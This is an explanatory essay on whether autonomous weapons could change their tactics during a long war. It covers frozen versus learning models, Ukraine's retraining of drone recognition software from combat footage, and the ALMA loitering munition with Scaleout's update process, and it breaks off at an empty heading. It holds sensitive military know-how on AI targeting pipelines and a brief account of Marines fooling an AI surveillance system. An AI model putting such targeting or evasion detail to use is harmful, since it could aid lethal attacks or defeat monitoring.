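# Whether autonomous weapons could change their tactics during a long war

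## What it means for a weapon to change its behaviour in the field

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Some air-defence guns have worked this way for decades, as have a few loitering munitions, which are armed drones that circle over an area until a target appears. Many newer drones and ground robots also use machine learning, which means engineers derive part of the software from examples or trial runs instead of writing every rule by hand. A tactic is a repeated way of acting against an opponent, such as a choice of route, time of day, angle of approach or grouping. Soldiers change their tactics constantly, and a war that lasts for months or years gives both sides time to study each other and adapt. Whether and how an autonomous weapon could do the same affects how far its own side can predict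 and control it.

The definition above is close to the Pentagon's, which DefenseScoop quoted in full in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The Pentagon includes weapons that operators can override, provided the weapons can attack without further input. A United Nations group of governmental experts has drafted a similar definition. Its draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text that defines such weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), though the text was not yet public.

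The Pentagon's definition does not mention learning, and a weapon can be autonomous without it. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, can search for radar transmitters for up to nine hours and attack one unsupervised. Federico Borsari notes in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, from about late 2023, that the Harpy cannot learn or change the rules of its mission. It attacks only transmitters within an area and a radio frequency band that a person chose in advance.

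### Models, training and use

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) divides the work of an autonomous machine into sensing, deciding and acting. A landmine has about the simplest decision step possible, which is to detonate if the load on it lies between two values. For harder tasks, programmers cannot foresee every situation, so they turn to machine learning. They start with a model, which is software that turns sensor readings into outputs such as "truck" or "turn left". Training then sets the model's adjustable numbers, called weights.

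Engineers train a model to recognise vehicles by giving it many labelled pictures and adjusting its weights until its labels match theirs. When they train a model to act, they often score its many attempts instead of giving it the right answers. The score is called a reward, and the training program adjusts the weights so that the model takes high-scoring actions more often. A model that outputs actions is called a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation.

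Engineers usually finish training before a machine enters service and then fix the weights, producing a frozen model. Boulanin and Verbruggen say this is because a system that keeps learning after deployment might learn something its makers never intended, and existing verification methods are poorly suited to that problem. In 2017 they found machine learning in weapons confined to experimental research, but that has changed. NPR reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that dozens of Ukrainian units use a small attack drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, whose on-board computer takes control for the last 500 metres of the flight.

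### Recognition, movement and tactics

A machine may improve at recognising objects, controlling its movement or choosing tactics, and progress in one does not imply progress in the others. The learned software in current drones mostly serves recognition and movement. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman, in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, describes a system that compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to steer towards a match, without understanding the situation as an operator would. Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons systems defy rigid attempts at arms control* quotes Laura Nolan, a software engineer and member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, who told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that the learned components typically sense the environment and the target, while people have to script what the weapon should do in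 each context.

Software that has learned to find a tank under a camouflage net has not learned when to attack it or from which side. If engineers retrain the recognition software every week, the drone may hit its targets more often but still approach them the same way every time.

### A supply robot with two roads

An unarmed robot can show how a choice of tactics can change. Suppose an army uses one to carry water and batteries to a forward position twice a day. The north road takes 20 minutes and the south road 40. In training, the robot earned 10 points for each delivery, lost 1 point for every ten minutes of travel, and lost 20 points if it came under fire. Nobody fired on either road at the time, so a trip earned 8 points by the north road and 6 by the south. Training stored those two numbers as weights, and the robot's policy is to take the road with the higher number.

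The robot goes north. After some weeks the enemy notices, posts an observer and shells half the trips. The robot survives, but a northern trip now earns 8 − 20 × ½ = −2 points on average, while the south road still earns 6. A frozen model with no information about recent trips keeps going north indefinitely, because its two numbers are still those for a quiet front. Four mechanisms might change the robot's behaviour.

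### Adaptation within a frozen model

A model's behaviour can change with recent experience while its weights stay the same, provided that one of its inputs records that experience. Suppose the engineers included shelled roads in the training runs and gave the policy a record of its last five trips. Training then adds another weight, which subtracts 3 points from a road's score for each recorded trip on which the robot came under fire there. One shelled trip lowers the north road's score from 8 to 5, below the south road's 6, and the robot goes south on its next trip, a few hours later.

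After five quiet trips, the shelling drops out of the record, so the north road scores 8 again and the robot drives back towards the same observer. An enemy who worked out this cycle could wait for the robot to return.

The soldiers at the forward position are the first to notice the change, when the robot arrives from the other direction. The engineers could have found it earlier by testing, since in this small model the same record always produces the same choice. A larger model with a longer memory has far more possible records than anyone can test. Behaviour can also vary without adaptation. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe randomised programs, such as one that makes a robot vacuum cleaner turn left or right at random when it meets an obstacle. Its actions vary under identical conditions, but not because of experience.

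### On-board learning

In on-board learning the machine changes its own weights, or its stored estimates of what works, while in service. Lawyers call this in situ or online learning. The supply robot could do it with one line of arithmetic after each trip:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.05 × (points earned − old estimate)

A shelled trip on the north road earns 8 − 20 = −12 points. Three in a row lower the estimate for that road from 8 to 7, then 6.05, then about 5.15, and the robot turns south. If only half of the trips are shelled, the switch takes two or three days. If the step were 0.2 instead of 0.05, a single shelled trip would lower the estimate to 4. The robot would then react within hours, but one stray shell would be enough to make it switch roads.

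Once the robot avoids the north road, it earns no more points there, so its low estimate for that road remains even if the observer leaves. Designers can make the robot occasionally try the road with the lower estimate, but it will then sometimes be shelled. A robot must survive the first shell to learn from it, and the new estimate is stored only in that robot, so a second robot still drives north and the engineers' copy of the model no longer matches the one in the field. Soldiers again first notice the change when the robot takes a new road. They would need a technician to read the stored numbers, which would not show whether shelling or long flood delays had lowered the estimate.

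### Fleet retraining and federated learning

In fleet retraining, people collect data from many machines, train a new model elsewhere and install it on all of them. If the army has fifty supply robots, a central office can gather their trip records and also count the robots that never came back. Its engineers train a new model in which the north road scores −2, test it and send it to all fifty robots, which start going south on the same day.

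The delay could be days or months, depending on how quickly the records travel, how long the tests last and how easily units can install the update. An engineer can see the change before any soldier does, but only if someone compares the roads that the old and new models choose, because a higher average score would not reveal the switch. The uniformity also helps the enemy, who can learn the habits of the other forty-nine robots by seeing one on the south road.

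Federated learning is the distributed form of fleet retraining. Each site trains on its own records and sends only the weight changes to a server, which combines them. Suppose the north road has a score of 8, and three depots would lower it by 12, 10 and 8 points based on their own records. The server averages these changes to 10 and sends all three depots a new score of −2. The central engineers see the size of the change but not the events behind it, because the trip records stay at the depots, as do the people who could recognise a bad record.

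### Rewriting by engineers

A programmer can also change the behaviour directly, by banning the robot from the north road in daylight or adding a third track to its map. This might take an afternoon for a ban or months for a redesign. In either case, the programmer knows the new tactic before the robot uses it.

The Canadian Press reported in *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn* (2026) that Ukrainian troops use computer programming and 3D printers to modify drones on the battlefield. Changes made there can arrive much sooner than changes made in a factory, though probably with less testing.

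Armies can combine the routes. The central office might send out a retrained model that also has a five-trip memory, and a local programmer might then add a ban. Someone who saw only the robot turn south could not tell which of these had caused the turn.

### Why a long war raises the question

The supply robot's trouble on the north road is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in. A recognition model trained on summer photographs of uncovered vehicles will probably also make more mistakes when there is snow, netting or decoys. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that people find it hard to tell what a deep neural network has learned, and therefore hard to predict how it will respond to data very different from its training set. Weather can cause such differences by chance, but an opponent will look for the ones that do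 the most damage.

In Ukraine, developing a countermeasure to a new battlefield technology takes six weeks on average, according to a French parliamentary committee's analysis cited by The Canadian Press. The figure covers military technology in general and does not measure how fast learned models go out of date. But if retraining a fleet took two months from first record to installation, the new model could arrive after the enemy had changed tactics again. Janis Kazocins, a former national security adviser to Latvia's president, gave the same news agency an example of a countermeasure that people chose without learning software. Ukrainian forces were detecting Russian drones by sound and shooting them down with heavy machine guns. The Russians then flew the drones 400 metres higher, out of range, which changed the conditions for every defender at once.

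A long war also produces data that weapons could learn from. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukrainian ground robots had completed more than 22,000 frontline missions in three months, or roughly 240 a day. It is unclear whether anyone records those missions in a form suitable for training.

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a US Department of Defense directive, requires enough testing to give confidence that the department's autonomous weapons will work as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries" taking realistic countermeasures. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not cover a supply robot that changed roads.

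### What LeCun's remark covers

In 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that almost no AI system of the time was autonomous. Engineers trained the systems in advance, he wrote, and the systems then carried out their tasks "with no way to spontaneously deviate from the original behavior". He was writing in a public exchange, chiefly about whether machines would seek to preserve themselves, which a forum member reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. By "autonomous", LeCun meant a machine that pursues an objective and devises new strategies for it in the real world. That definition is narrower than the Pentagon's and would exclude the Harpy.

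His remark applies to adaptation within a frozen model. When the robot turns south because its record of five trips includes shelling, it is following its trained policy, and it is following the same policy when it later goes north again. The turn can still surprise people who never tested that case, so his remark does not mean the robot will be predictable.

A weapon with on-board learning keeps training after it is deployed, and LeCun addressed that case separately. Judging the technology of 2019, he said that machines could find new strategies in games and simple simulations, but that their learning methods were far too inefficient for real use. About four years later, Borsari still saw no evidence of self-learning, fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield.

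LeCun's remark also doesn't cover fleet retraining or rewriting by engineers, since people make those changes and they need not arise spontaneously. The distinction hardly matters to an enemy observer on the north road, who sees only that the robots came his way on Monday but not on Tuesday. LeCun's description fits a weapon whose model stays frozen during a single mission. In a six-month campaign with a new model every few weeks, it fits only the periods between updates.

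Assessing a weapon that is said to adapt means asking what changes (recognition, movement or tactics), who or what changes it, how fast the change reaches the field, and who checks it.

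## Ukraine: retraining drone software from combat footage

Ukraine runs the largest publicly known programme of fleet retraining in a war. Drone crews send video to DELTA, the battle-management system Ukrainian forces use to share information about the front. People label objects in some of the images, engineers train recognition software on the labelled images, and the new versions go onto drones. The software mostly learns to find and follow objects, and people still make nearly all the changes in tactics.

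### From footage to a new model

Only a small part of the video archive is labelled. By June 2026 the archive held more than two million hours of drone footage and was growing by over five terabytes a day, according to Ritters's *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (2026). The defence ministry has built a platform for the labelled images called Avengers Labs, which British officials call Avengers AI Labs. It holds 5 million annotated frames of tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Most of the frames come from DELTA, and the ministry keeps adding more.

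The five million frames, each a single still image, come from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to a statement by Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, that RBC-Ukraine carried in March 2026. That is roughly 50 to 500 frames a flight. Played as continuous video at 25 frames a second, they would last about 56 hours.

Some press accounts describe five million videos instead. One is *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, in which the Ukrainian news agency УНІАН summarises reporting by The New York Times. The difference matters for tactics, because a labelled still shows what a target looked like but not how the drone approached it or whether the attack worked.

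The same summary describes how a company uses the platform. Developers first decide what the weapon should attack and pick thousands or tens of thousands of images of that type of target. They train the model in a sandbox, an isolated computer system on a cloud service outside Ukraine, and count how often it raises a false alarm or misses a target. Once the model performs well, they can load it onto the fire-control computer of an aerial, ground or naval drone. A category on the platform, such as "tanks", then appears in the weapon's menu.

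In an invented example of one such cycle, testers have 100 pictures of trucks, half of them under a new kind of net, and 100 pictures of barns. The old model finds 45 of the 50 uncovered trucks but only 10 of the netted ones, and labels 4 barns as trucks. Annotators then label a few thousand fresh pictures of nets, and engineers train a new model on the old and new pictures together. The new model finds 43 uncovered trucks and 35 netted ones, 23 more in total, but it labels 9 barns as trucks, 5 more than before. Somebody has to decide whether finding the extra trucks justifies the extra errors, which depends a good deal on whether a pilot will look at each detection before an attack.

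The ministry has itself used the dataset to train a detection system inside DELTA. The system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and, by the ministry's count, detects 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. The ministry gives no false alarm rate and does not explain how it counted the targets that the software missed. The figure is also not evidence of improvement, since officials were already claiming 70 per cent by October 2025, according to Odessa Journal's *Ukrainian Defence Ministry showcases DELTA system and AI platform Avengers*. The software may have improved while Russian troops became better at concealing their vehicles, or officials may be repeating an old number.

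### How long a cycle takes and who approves it

When it announced the platform, the ministry did not say how long it takes to turn new footage into an installed update. VTC News, a Vietnamese outlet, reported that developers send adjusted software back to units after a few weeks or even days, but gave no source.

West, Keene and colleagues describe the most specific case, from mid-2022, in *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an article in the Australian Army Journal. Russian troops had begun to use camouflage and decoys that confused the recognition software on small Ukrainian reconnaissance drones. Ukrainian soldiers worked with volunteer technicians elsewhere, who retrained the model on new pictures of the camouflage, and the drones in the field received a software patch within days. West and colleagues cite a press report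 of December 2024 and a think-tank study of 2025 for this account, both published more than two years after the events. Even if the timing is right, it comes from one urgent repair by volunteers, and the ministry's much larger platform may be faster or slower.

The small size of the models probably helps. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, found that Ukrainian companies deliberately train small, specialised models on limited datasets and run them on cheap chips, which makes them quick to update. The new model still has to be installed on drones that units already have, though, and nobody has published figures on how many drones at the front carry the latest version.

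Even less is public about who approves a release. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* mentions two institutions that come close to doing so. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology cluster, funds and codifies weapons, and a scheme called Test in Ukraine tries them out in combat. Both deal with a weapon as a product, so a drone that has passed through them might not have to do so again when only its recognition model changes. The ministry did not set out a rule for that case when it presented Avengers Labs.

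West and colleagues consider the informal repair of 2022 useful but risky. Units that change their own equipment without technical regulation may skip quality checks, and two units that each work with a local team may end up with differently configured drones. They want the Australian Army to produce, test and install updates within 24 to 72 hours, using specialists near the front who would first try each new model on a simulated copy. The army would approve limits in advance, such as the permitted types of model and the range of mission settings, and authorised users could then make changes within them. They cite electronic warfare as a precedent, where support units already send aircraft new files of enemy radar signals during operations.

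The comparison is limited because a specialist can read a radar file line by line, whereas retraining changes a great many of a model's weights at once. The people who approve the retrained model have to rely on test results, like those for the trucks and barns above, and trust that the test pictures resemble what the drone will meet.

### Access for companies and allies

Ukraine opened its battlefield data to allies in March 2026 so that they could train drone software on it, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). Ritters described this as direct access to the two million hours of footage. Fedorov described narrower access, saying partners could train models on the platform without direct access to sensitive databases. A data partnership with Germany, built on DELTA, followed in April, according to DroneXL (2026). By August the ministry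 had signed its first licensing agreements with Ukrainian companies, and УНІАН later reported about 30 Ukrainian users.

On 24 August, President Volodymyr Zelensky and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an AI agreement in Kyiv. In its announcement, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, the UK government called Britain the first international partner to get access to Avengers AI Labs. A month later, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for it. According to *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026), Ukraine had already shared training data with allies but had not let a foreign country use its platform for training models on that data.

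Companies get the data free in return for licensing any software they develop to the Ukrainian army, so a British improvement could end up on a Ukrainian drone. The first British pilot projects are not yet close to producing one. One project uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that guard military bases, and another is about low-power chips for future drones and robots. The companies invited in September are to work on equipment that still works when communications are poor or satellite navigation has failed.

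Ukraine's defence ministry says, in a statement cited by Livingstone, that it anonymises the data and releases them after a delay to avoid endangering soldiers who are still fighting. The ministry has not disclosed how long the delay is. If it were two months, a foreign company could not have responded to the camouflage of 2022 within days, because it would not yet have had pictures of it. The ministry also requires British companies to work inside a secure perimeter, from which they cannot download the dataset.

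УНІАН reports that companies using the sandbox have no direct access to the videos, so a developer whose model misses a certain kind of truck may not be able to check the footage to see why. Federated learning raises a similar difficulty.

### What the software does in flight

The ministry names two common uses for models trained on the dataset. In the first, an operator picks a target and the drone corrects its own path during the last part of the flight. In the second, a machine goes to a designated area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". Only the second use could involve an autonomous weapon as defined earlier, and only if no person has to confirm the target.

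The first kind, terminal guidance, is much more common in published accounts. NPR watched a demonstration outside Kyiv by The Fourth Law, the company that makes the Lupynis drone. A pilot flew towards a car that an employee was driving, selected it on his screen and waited for a red flash showing that the software had locked on. He then let go of the control stick, and the drone steered itself to the car. The company had trained the recognition software on hours of combat footage. Other makers have managed without such footage. For example, the Ukrainian system ZIR, which fits on various drones, was trained on publicly available data, according to The Decoder.

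VTC News described a combat flight by another such drone, the Bumblebee, developed by a secretive defence-technology project. Reconnaissance had found signs of a Russian drone crew in abandoned warehouses near the border village of Borysivka. Two Ukrainian pilots attacked with ordinary drones, but Russian jamming broke their radio links and the drones crashed. A third pilot, Lipa, then flew a Bumblebee to the area. His navigator confirmed the target by comparing the camera picture with a digital map. Lipa locked on to the east side of a warehouse and flipped a switch to hand control to the drone. Near the ground the drone lost contact with both men, but it kept the target in view, continued adjusting its speed and direction, and hit the outer wall. It is not known whether it injured anyone. By spring 2025 Bumblebees had made more than 1,000 combat flights, according to the manufacturer's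 documents.

The think tank CSIS found that terminal guidance raises the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If every drone has the same chance of hitting, a unit needs an average of 5 to 10 drones per hit at the lower rates and between 1.2 and 1.5 at the higher ones. This is consistent with CSIS's statement that one or two drones often achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine.

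These figures come from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, not from a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software. Manufacturers have an interest in a high number, and crews might save the better drones for targets that suit those drones. A large gain is still plausible because, according to CSIS, the drone no longer needs a stable radio link or a highly skilled pilot at the end of the flight.

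Those gains do not require the drone to learn in service. Its higher hit rate comes from a model that engineers finished before its first flight. The drone usually destroys itself on impact during that flight, so it has no later flight in which to use anything it learned on board. Its video can help train later models if it arrives, but the final seconds under heavy jamming, which would be among the most useful for training, may often be missing. In the attack near Borysivka, a second drone filmed the impact.

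Error rates for the recognition software are harder to interpret. According to УНІАН, the head of one company told The New York Times that his combat model had produced less than 5 per cent false alarms in training. Suppose such a model examines 1,000 objects, of which 20 are tanks, and finds all the tanks. If 5 per cent is the share of other objects that it wrongly labels as tanks, it raises 49 false alarms. If 5 per cent is the share of its alarms that are false, it raises about one. A soldier who launches a drone to search for tanks on its own would need to know which meaning applies and how the rate changes when the front looks different from the training pictures.

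CSIS also found that full autonomy did not exist on the Ukrainian battlefield. The Decoder reported this in 2026, but the finding is older. The CSIS report is very probably the one by Kateryna Bondar that West and colleagues cite and date to 2025, and it describes drone purchases made in 2024. Most AI-equipped drones still need a pilot to confirm the target, according to УНІАН, but both Russia and Ukraine have now used a small number of fully autonomous attack drones. One such Russian drone killed three people in a southern Ukrainian town in July, according to Головне в Україні's *Україна відкрила союзникам унікальну базу з п'яти мільйонів бойових відео*, which also draws on The New York Times. Fedorov, who has since left the ministry, has set up an investment fund that aims to bring fully autonomous weapons to the battlefield next year.

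### Ground robots

Ground robots that carry supplies or fight often survive a mission, so they could in principle learn from one to the next. Zelensky's figure of 22,000 missions covers the first quarter of 2026. In the same announcement, he said that drones and ground robots alone had captured a Russian position. He listed seven types of robot used in the operation, including the Ratel, the TerMIT and the Protector.

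Most of the 22,000 missions were probably remotely controlled, although The Decoder's report of the announcement does not give a breakdown. CSIS found that people had manually steered the robots from a distance in a similar Ukrainian operation near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, in December 2024. It also judged that work on autonomous functions for ground vehicles was still at an early experimental stage. That was over a year before the 2026 figure, so the remotely controlled share may have fallen since, but the number of missions alone does not show whether it has.

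A shortage of infantry gave the army a pressing reason to send so many machines, and this reason had little to do with their software. Livingstone (2026), in *'We don't have infantry'*, reported that front-line units often had only 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and that in some sectors no more than 12 soldiers held 5 to 10 kilometres of front. She described machines and the "skeleton crews" that control them taking over work from infantry. When a remotely controlled robot starts taking better routes, that is because its driver has learned.

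### How each side answered the other

The retraining of 2022 was one of a series of adaptations during the war, and most of the others did not involve retraining. As cheap drones became common, both armies put up nets, fitted cages to vehicles and jammed radio links. Ukrainian engineers responded by making their drones less dependent on radio. Some drones trailed a fibre-optic cable, and others received software to guide them through the last part of the flight. In 2024 the Ukrainian armed forces made their first bulk purchase of AI-equipped drones. They bought 10,000, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the roughly two million drones the country made that year.

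Russian specialists then examined a damaged Bumblebee that Russian forces had captured at the front and wrote two technical intelligence reports on it, according to VTC News. They listed weaknesses of the prototype but concluded that the technology would prove effective and spread. CSIS found that an opponent can copy hardware within weeks, while encryption makes the software on a captured drone much slower to reverse-engineer.

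Russia has also fielded AI drones. UNN reported in 2026 that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky on defence technology, had described Russian drones whose AI could make them harder for Ukrainian electronic intelligence to detect. In the same article, the military expert Oleksandr Kovalenko said that Russia was one or two steps behind Ukraine in some areas, but that Ukraine was often slow to respond to new threats in practice. He thought, for example, that Ukraine should have begun preparing for jet-powered drones in January 2024.

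Some sources put the pace of these exchanges at six weeks. The trade site C-UAS Hub reported that drone designs were changing that often when Britain and Ukraine signed a technology agreement in June 2025. Like the French parliamentary estimate of six weeks, this figure is not a retraining time, because it covers changes to frames, radios and cables as well as software.

### Who did the learning

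УНІАН has also reported that Russia found a way to counter Ukrainian AI drones. An expert it quoted said that people can still fool AI at this early stage, though perhaps only for a time, because AI systems learn. In 2022, soldiers noticed the new camouflage and volunteers then retrained the model. The model's weights did not change during flight, so the drones would have kept missing the same vehicles if nobody had sent in pictures.

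The retrained model learned patterns of colour and shape that distinguish a camouflaged vehicle from its surroundings and that no programmer wrote down. This improvement in recognition can affect tactics indirectly, because a drone that can find its target from farther away gives its pilot more choices. CSIS reported that automatic recognition now works at one kilometre on average in combat, up from 300 metres. A pilot can therefore hand over control sooner, perhaps before the drone reaches the worst of the jamming, but the pilot or the unit still has to decide to do so.

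Much of the rest is in people's heads or in the design of the machines. Near Borysivka, the Ukrainians chose the warehouse as a target and switched to a different weapon after ordinary drones failed. Engineers had already concluded from many earlier losses that the last part of the flight should not depend on a radio link. The Bumblebee's software did not record the first two failures or decide to attack a third time. Lipa said afterwards that the Russians would have to move, which would also have been a change of tactics made by people.

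West and colleagues use the word "tactical" more broadly, for changes that come quickly enough to matter in the next engagement. One of their examples is an overnight update that enables a drone to recognise a new enemy uniform. Under the definition used here, that update changes what the drone recognises, not its tactics. Other changes they propose would alter tactics, such as setting a route-clearing robot to favour speed over stealth, but a person would choose the new setting. They regard adaptation during contact with the enemy as unrealistic with current technology.

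West and colleagues also describe an exercise in which US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting and by hiding under cardboard boxes. They argue that a retrained system would have caught the Marines on the following days. That is plausible for somersaults and boxes, but nobody tested it, and the Marines could have tried something else on the second day. Even when the fault lies in the model, people do much of the work, because retraining deals with tricks they have already noticed and labelled.

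Combat footage might one day teach software tactics too. In a Reuters interview carried by ThePrint in December 2024, a man named Dmitriev called another Ukrainian collection of drone video "experience which can be turned into mathematics" and said that an AI program could study the trajectories and angles at which weapons work best. Some of the necessary material exists. The footage shows soldiers jumping aside and drivers swerving to avoid drones, according to UNITED24 Media, and DELTA records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit every day.

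A program needs records of failures as well as hits, and the circumstances of each. It also learns little about choices that pilots rarely made. If every supply robot in the earlier example had taken the north road, an archive of 22,000 trips could show how dangerous that road was but would contain nothing about the south road. Records from drone pilots who nearly always attack from the same side have a similar gap. Learning even a simple tactic can also require many missions, which is especially difficult when the enemy changes his behaviour while the records accumulate.

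If software begins to shape tactics in Ukraine, it may do so first at headquarters. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the AI centre that the defence ministry founded in March 2026, wants a single system that recommends decisions to human commanders at every level, from front-line units to strategic command (Hunder, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*, 2026). He expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years if the fighting continues. Britain is considering using Avengers data for "decision support" as well as target identification (Rozouvan, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, 2026). A commander who accepted such a system's advice on routes or timing would change the tactics of many drones at once without changing the weights on any of them, so inspecting only the drones would not reveal the change.

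## Scaleout and ALMA: updating drone models near the front line

In 2022, Ukrainian soldiers relied on volunteers elsewhere to retrain their drones' software on pictures of new Russian camouflage. Scaleout Systems, a small Swedish company, sells software that lets units do this retraining near the front and share the improvements without sharing the pictures. According to some press accounts, the software learns during combat, which would be on-board learning. The company's technical descriptions better fit a federated form of fleet retraining, done on computers on the ground.

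Researchers from Uppsala University founded Scaleout in 2018 to bring machine learning to civilian trucks, and the company turned to defence after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to Головне в Україні. It had grown to 15 employees by September 2025, according to Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025). DIANA, NATO's accelerator for technology start-ups, supports a Scaleout project on aerial reconnaissance. Scaleout (2024) cited distribution shift in conflict zones as the reason for the project when announcing it, though it did not use that term.

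### The winter demonstration

ALMA (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition) is a project of the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors to build a cheap loitering munition. The companies showed it publicly in Sweden in January 2026, with Scaleout's software on board. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the system started with just the press of a button. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, located possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds and needed no radio contact. People had set its parameters in advance, and a pilot stood by to take over. Amir (2026) adds in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a map that a person had drawn.

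For those five minutes the drone met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, even though a pilot was standing by. When Tom's Hardware described the demonstration, NATO had placed no official order and nobody had used ALMA in combat.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains the software behind a strike demonstration at Karlskoga, in snow and fog at −18 °C. This may be the same event as Scaleout's public demonstration with BAE, because the company's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, mentions the same temperature when discussing that demonstration. Tom's Hardware treats them as separate events.

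The software has five parts. A small pretrained recognition model finds vehicles in the camera picture, a second program works out where each vehicle is, and a third ranks the vehicles with a weighted scoring formula. The last two steer the drone to where it last detected its target or, once the target is back in view, towards the target. Scaleout describes only the recognition model as trained.

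The drone's behaviour does depend on what its camera has just recorded. It averages many sightings of the same vehicle to estimate the vehicle's position to within one or two metres. It remembers that position when the vehicle disappears behind cover, and it can switch targets if a vehicle with a higher score comes into view. The drone adapts in these ways while its model stays frozen, as the supply robot did with its record of five trips.

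Scaleout goes further on its home page, *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, where it says it enabled the drones in the winter demonstration "to learn and operate" without central data links. But its technical account does not list retraining among the things the team tested in flight. The company acknowledges that heavy fog challenged the recognition models, which would have been a good occasion to show a quick update, but it does not report one.

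### A desert model in a city

In its summary of a September 2026 Ars Technica report, Головне в Україні wrote that the new algorithms can continue training during a combat mission. It also made the most specific claim about speed, that new sensor data make it possible to adapt a model from desert to city conditions within one day.

The outlet did not attribute either statement to a named person, and it mentioned no test. It separately quoted Hellander as saying that if algorithms update within a day or an operation and keep learning from current data, this creates a lasting advantage. He explained why such speed would be valuable but did not say that Scaleout had achieved it.

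One day could be enough to update a recognition model. Suppose engineers need 2,000 labelled pictures of the city and an annotator takes 20 seconds over each. Four annotators would finish in under three hours. The model at Karlskoga was small enough to run on a circuit board that hobbyists can buy, so retraining it on a ground server would probably take hours at most. That leaves part of the day for tests and installation, if somebody has already flown over the city and recorded suitable pictures.

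A fast update does not necessarily improve the model. Judging the claim would require knowing how many vehicles the model found in the city, and how many false alarms it raised, before and after the update. It would also require retesting the model in the desert, because a model retrained only on city pictures may do worse there. The Karlskoga account covers one snowy site and does not include a move to a different landscape.

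Even if the claim is accurate, it concerns only recognition. A retrained model might pick out a vehicle between parked cars and market stalls, but in Scaleout's design, the scoring formula, the steering programs and the limits that people set for the mission would still determine the drone's approach and timing.

Better recognition can change which target the drone attacks, even if the formula for ranking targets stays the same. In a hypothetical example, the formula multiplies a vehicle's importance by the model's confidence that it has identified the vehicle correctly. A radar vehicle worth 10 points is under an unfamiliar net, so the model's confidence is only 0.4 and the vehicle scores 4. A command vehicle worth 6 points, recognised with a confidence of 0.9, scores 5.4, so the drone attacks it. After engineers retrain the model on pictures of the net, its confidence in the radar vehicle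 rises to 0.8. The radar vehicle now scores 8 and becomes the target. A test that counted only correct detections would show the improvement but not the change in the order of attack.

### How a new model reaches the drone

In TechRadar's September 2026 interview *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, Hellander describes a process with several human steps. Software first picks out the frames most likely to improve the model, such as those with unfamiliar objects or uncertain detections. Engineers call this active learning, although the model's weights do not change at this stage. A person labels the selected frames. A computer on the ground then retrains the model on them and tests the new version against a benchmark, a fixed set of pictures with known answers. Before an operator approves the new version, it can also run beside the current one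 in "shadow mode", producing detections without controlling anything.

Hellander said that a device which loses its connection keeps working with its "last approved model" and stores its detections until the link returns. The drone then follows a failsafe that people approved beforehand. Depending on the mission, it may continue a limited task, return, hold its position or land. He acknowledged that on-board learning exists in research, but said that uncontrolled retraining in mid-mission "creates serious assurance problems". This is hard to reconcile with the press claim that the algorithms train during a combat mission, unless "mission" means the whole operation, including the work on the ground. A year earlier, in the article by Uppsala University, Hellander had called for models "that can be adapted in real time", which suggests something faster than a process that requires hand labelling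 and an operator's approval.

In a test with the Swedish Air Force, Scaleout connected two ground computers, one at an air base and one in a laboratory in Uppsala, then degraded and finally cut the laboratory's link. Tom's Hardware reports that the isolated computer kept up both detection and "active learning" at full frame rate. That term can easily mislead, because in Hellander's sense it means that the computer went on choosing frames for a person to label. When the link came back, the computer sent its backlog in order of priority, with critical alerts and warnings of drift (the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change) ahead of model updates. The test supports the claim that the system keeps working when it loses its connection, but it did not measure whether a model improved during the interruption.

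The company's statements also differ on how much people are involved in updates. Scaleout's February account says its platform can send updated models to single drones or whole swarms "without manual intervention", while Hellander says an operator approves each new version. These could both be true if a person approves each version and the software then distributes it. If an army switched off the approval step, the system would be much faster but much less predictable.

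### Averaging the weights of three sites

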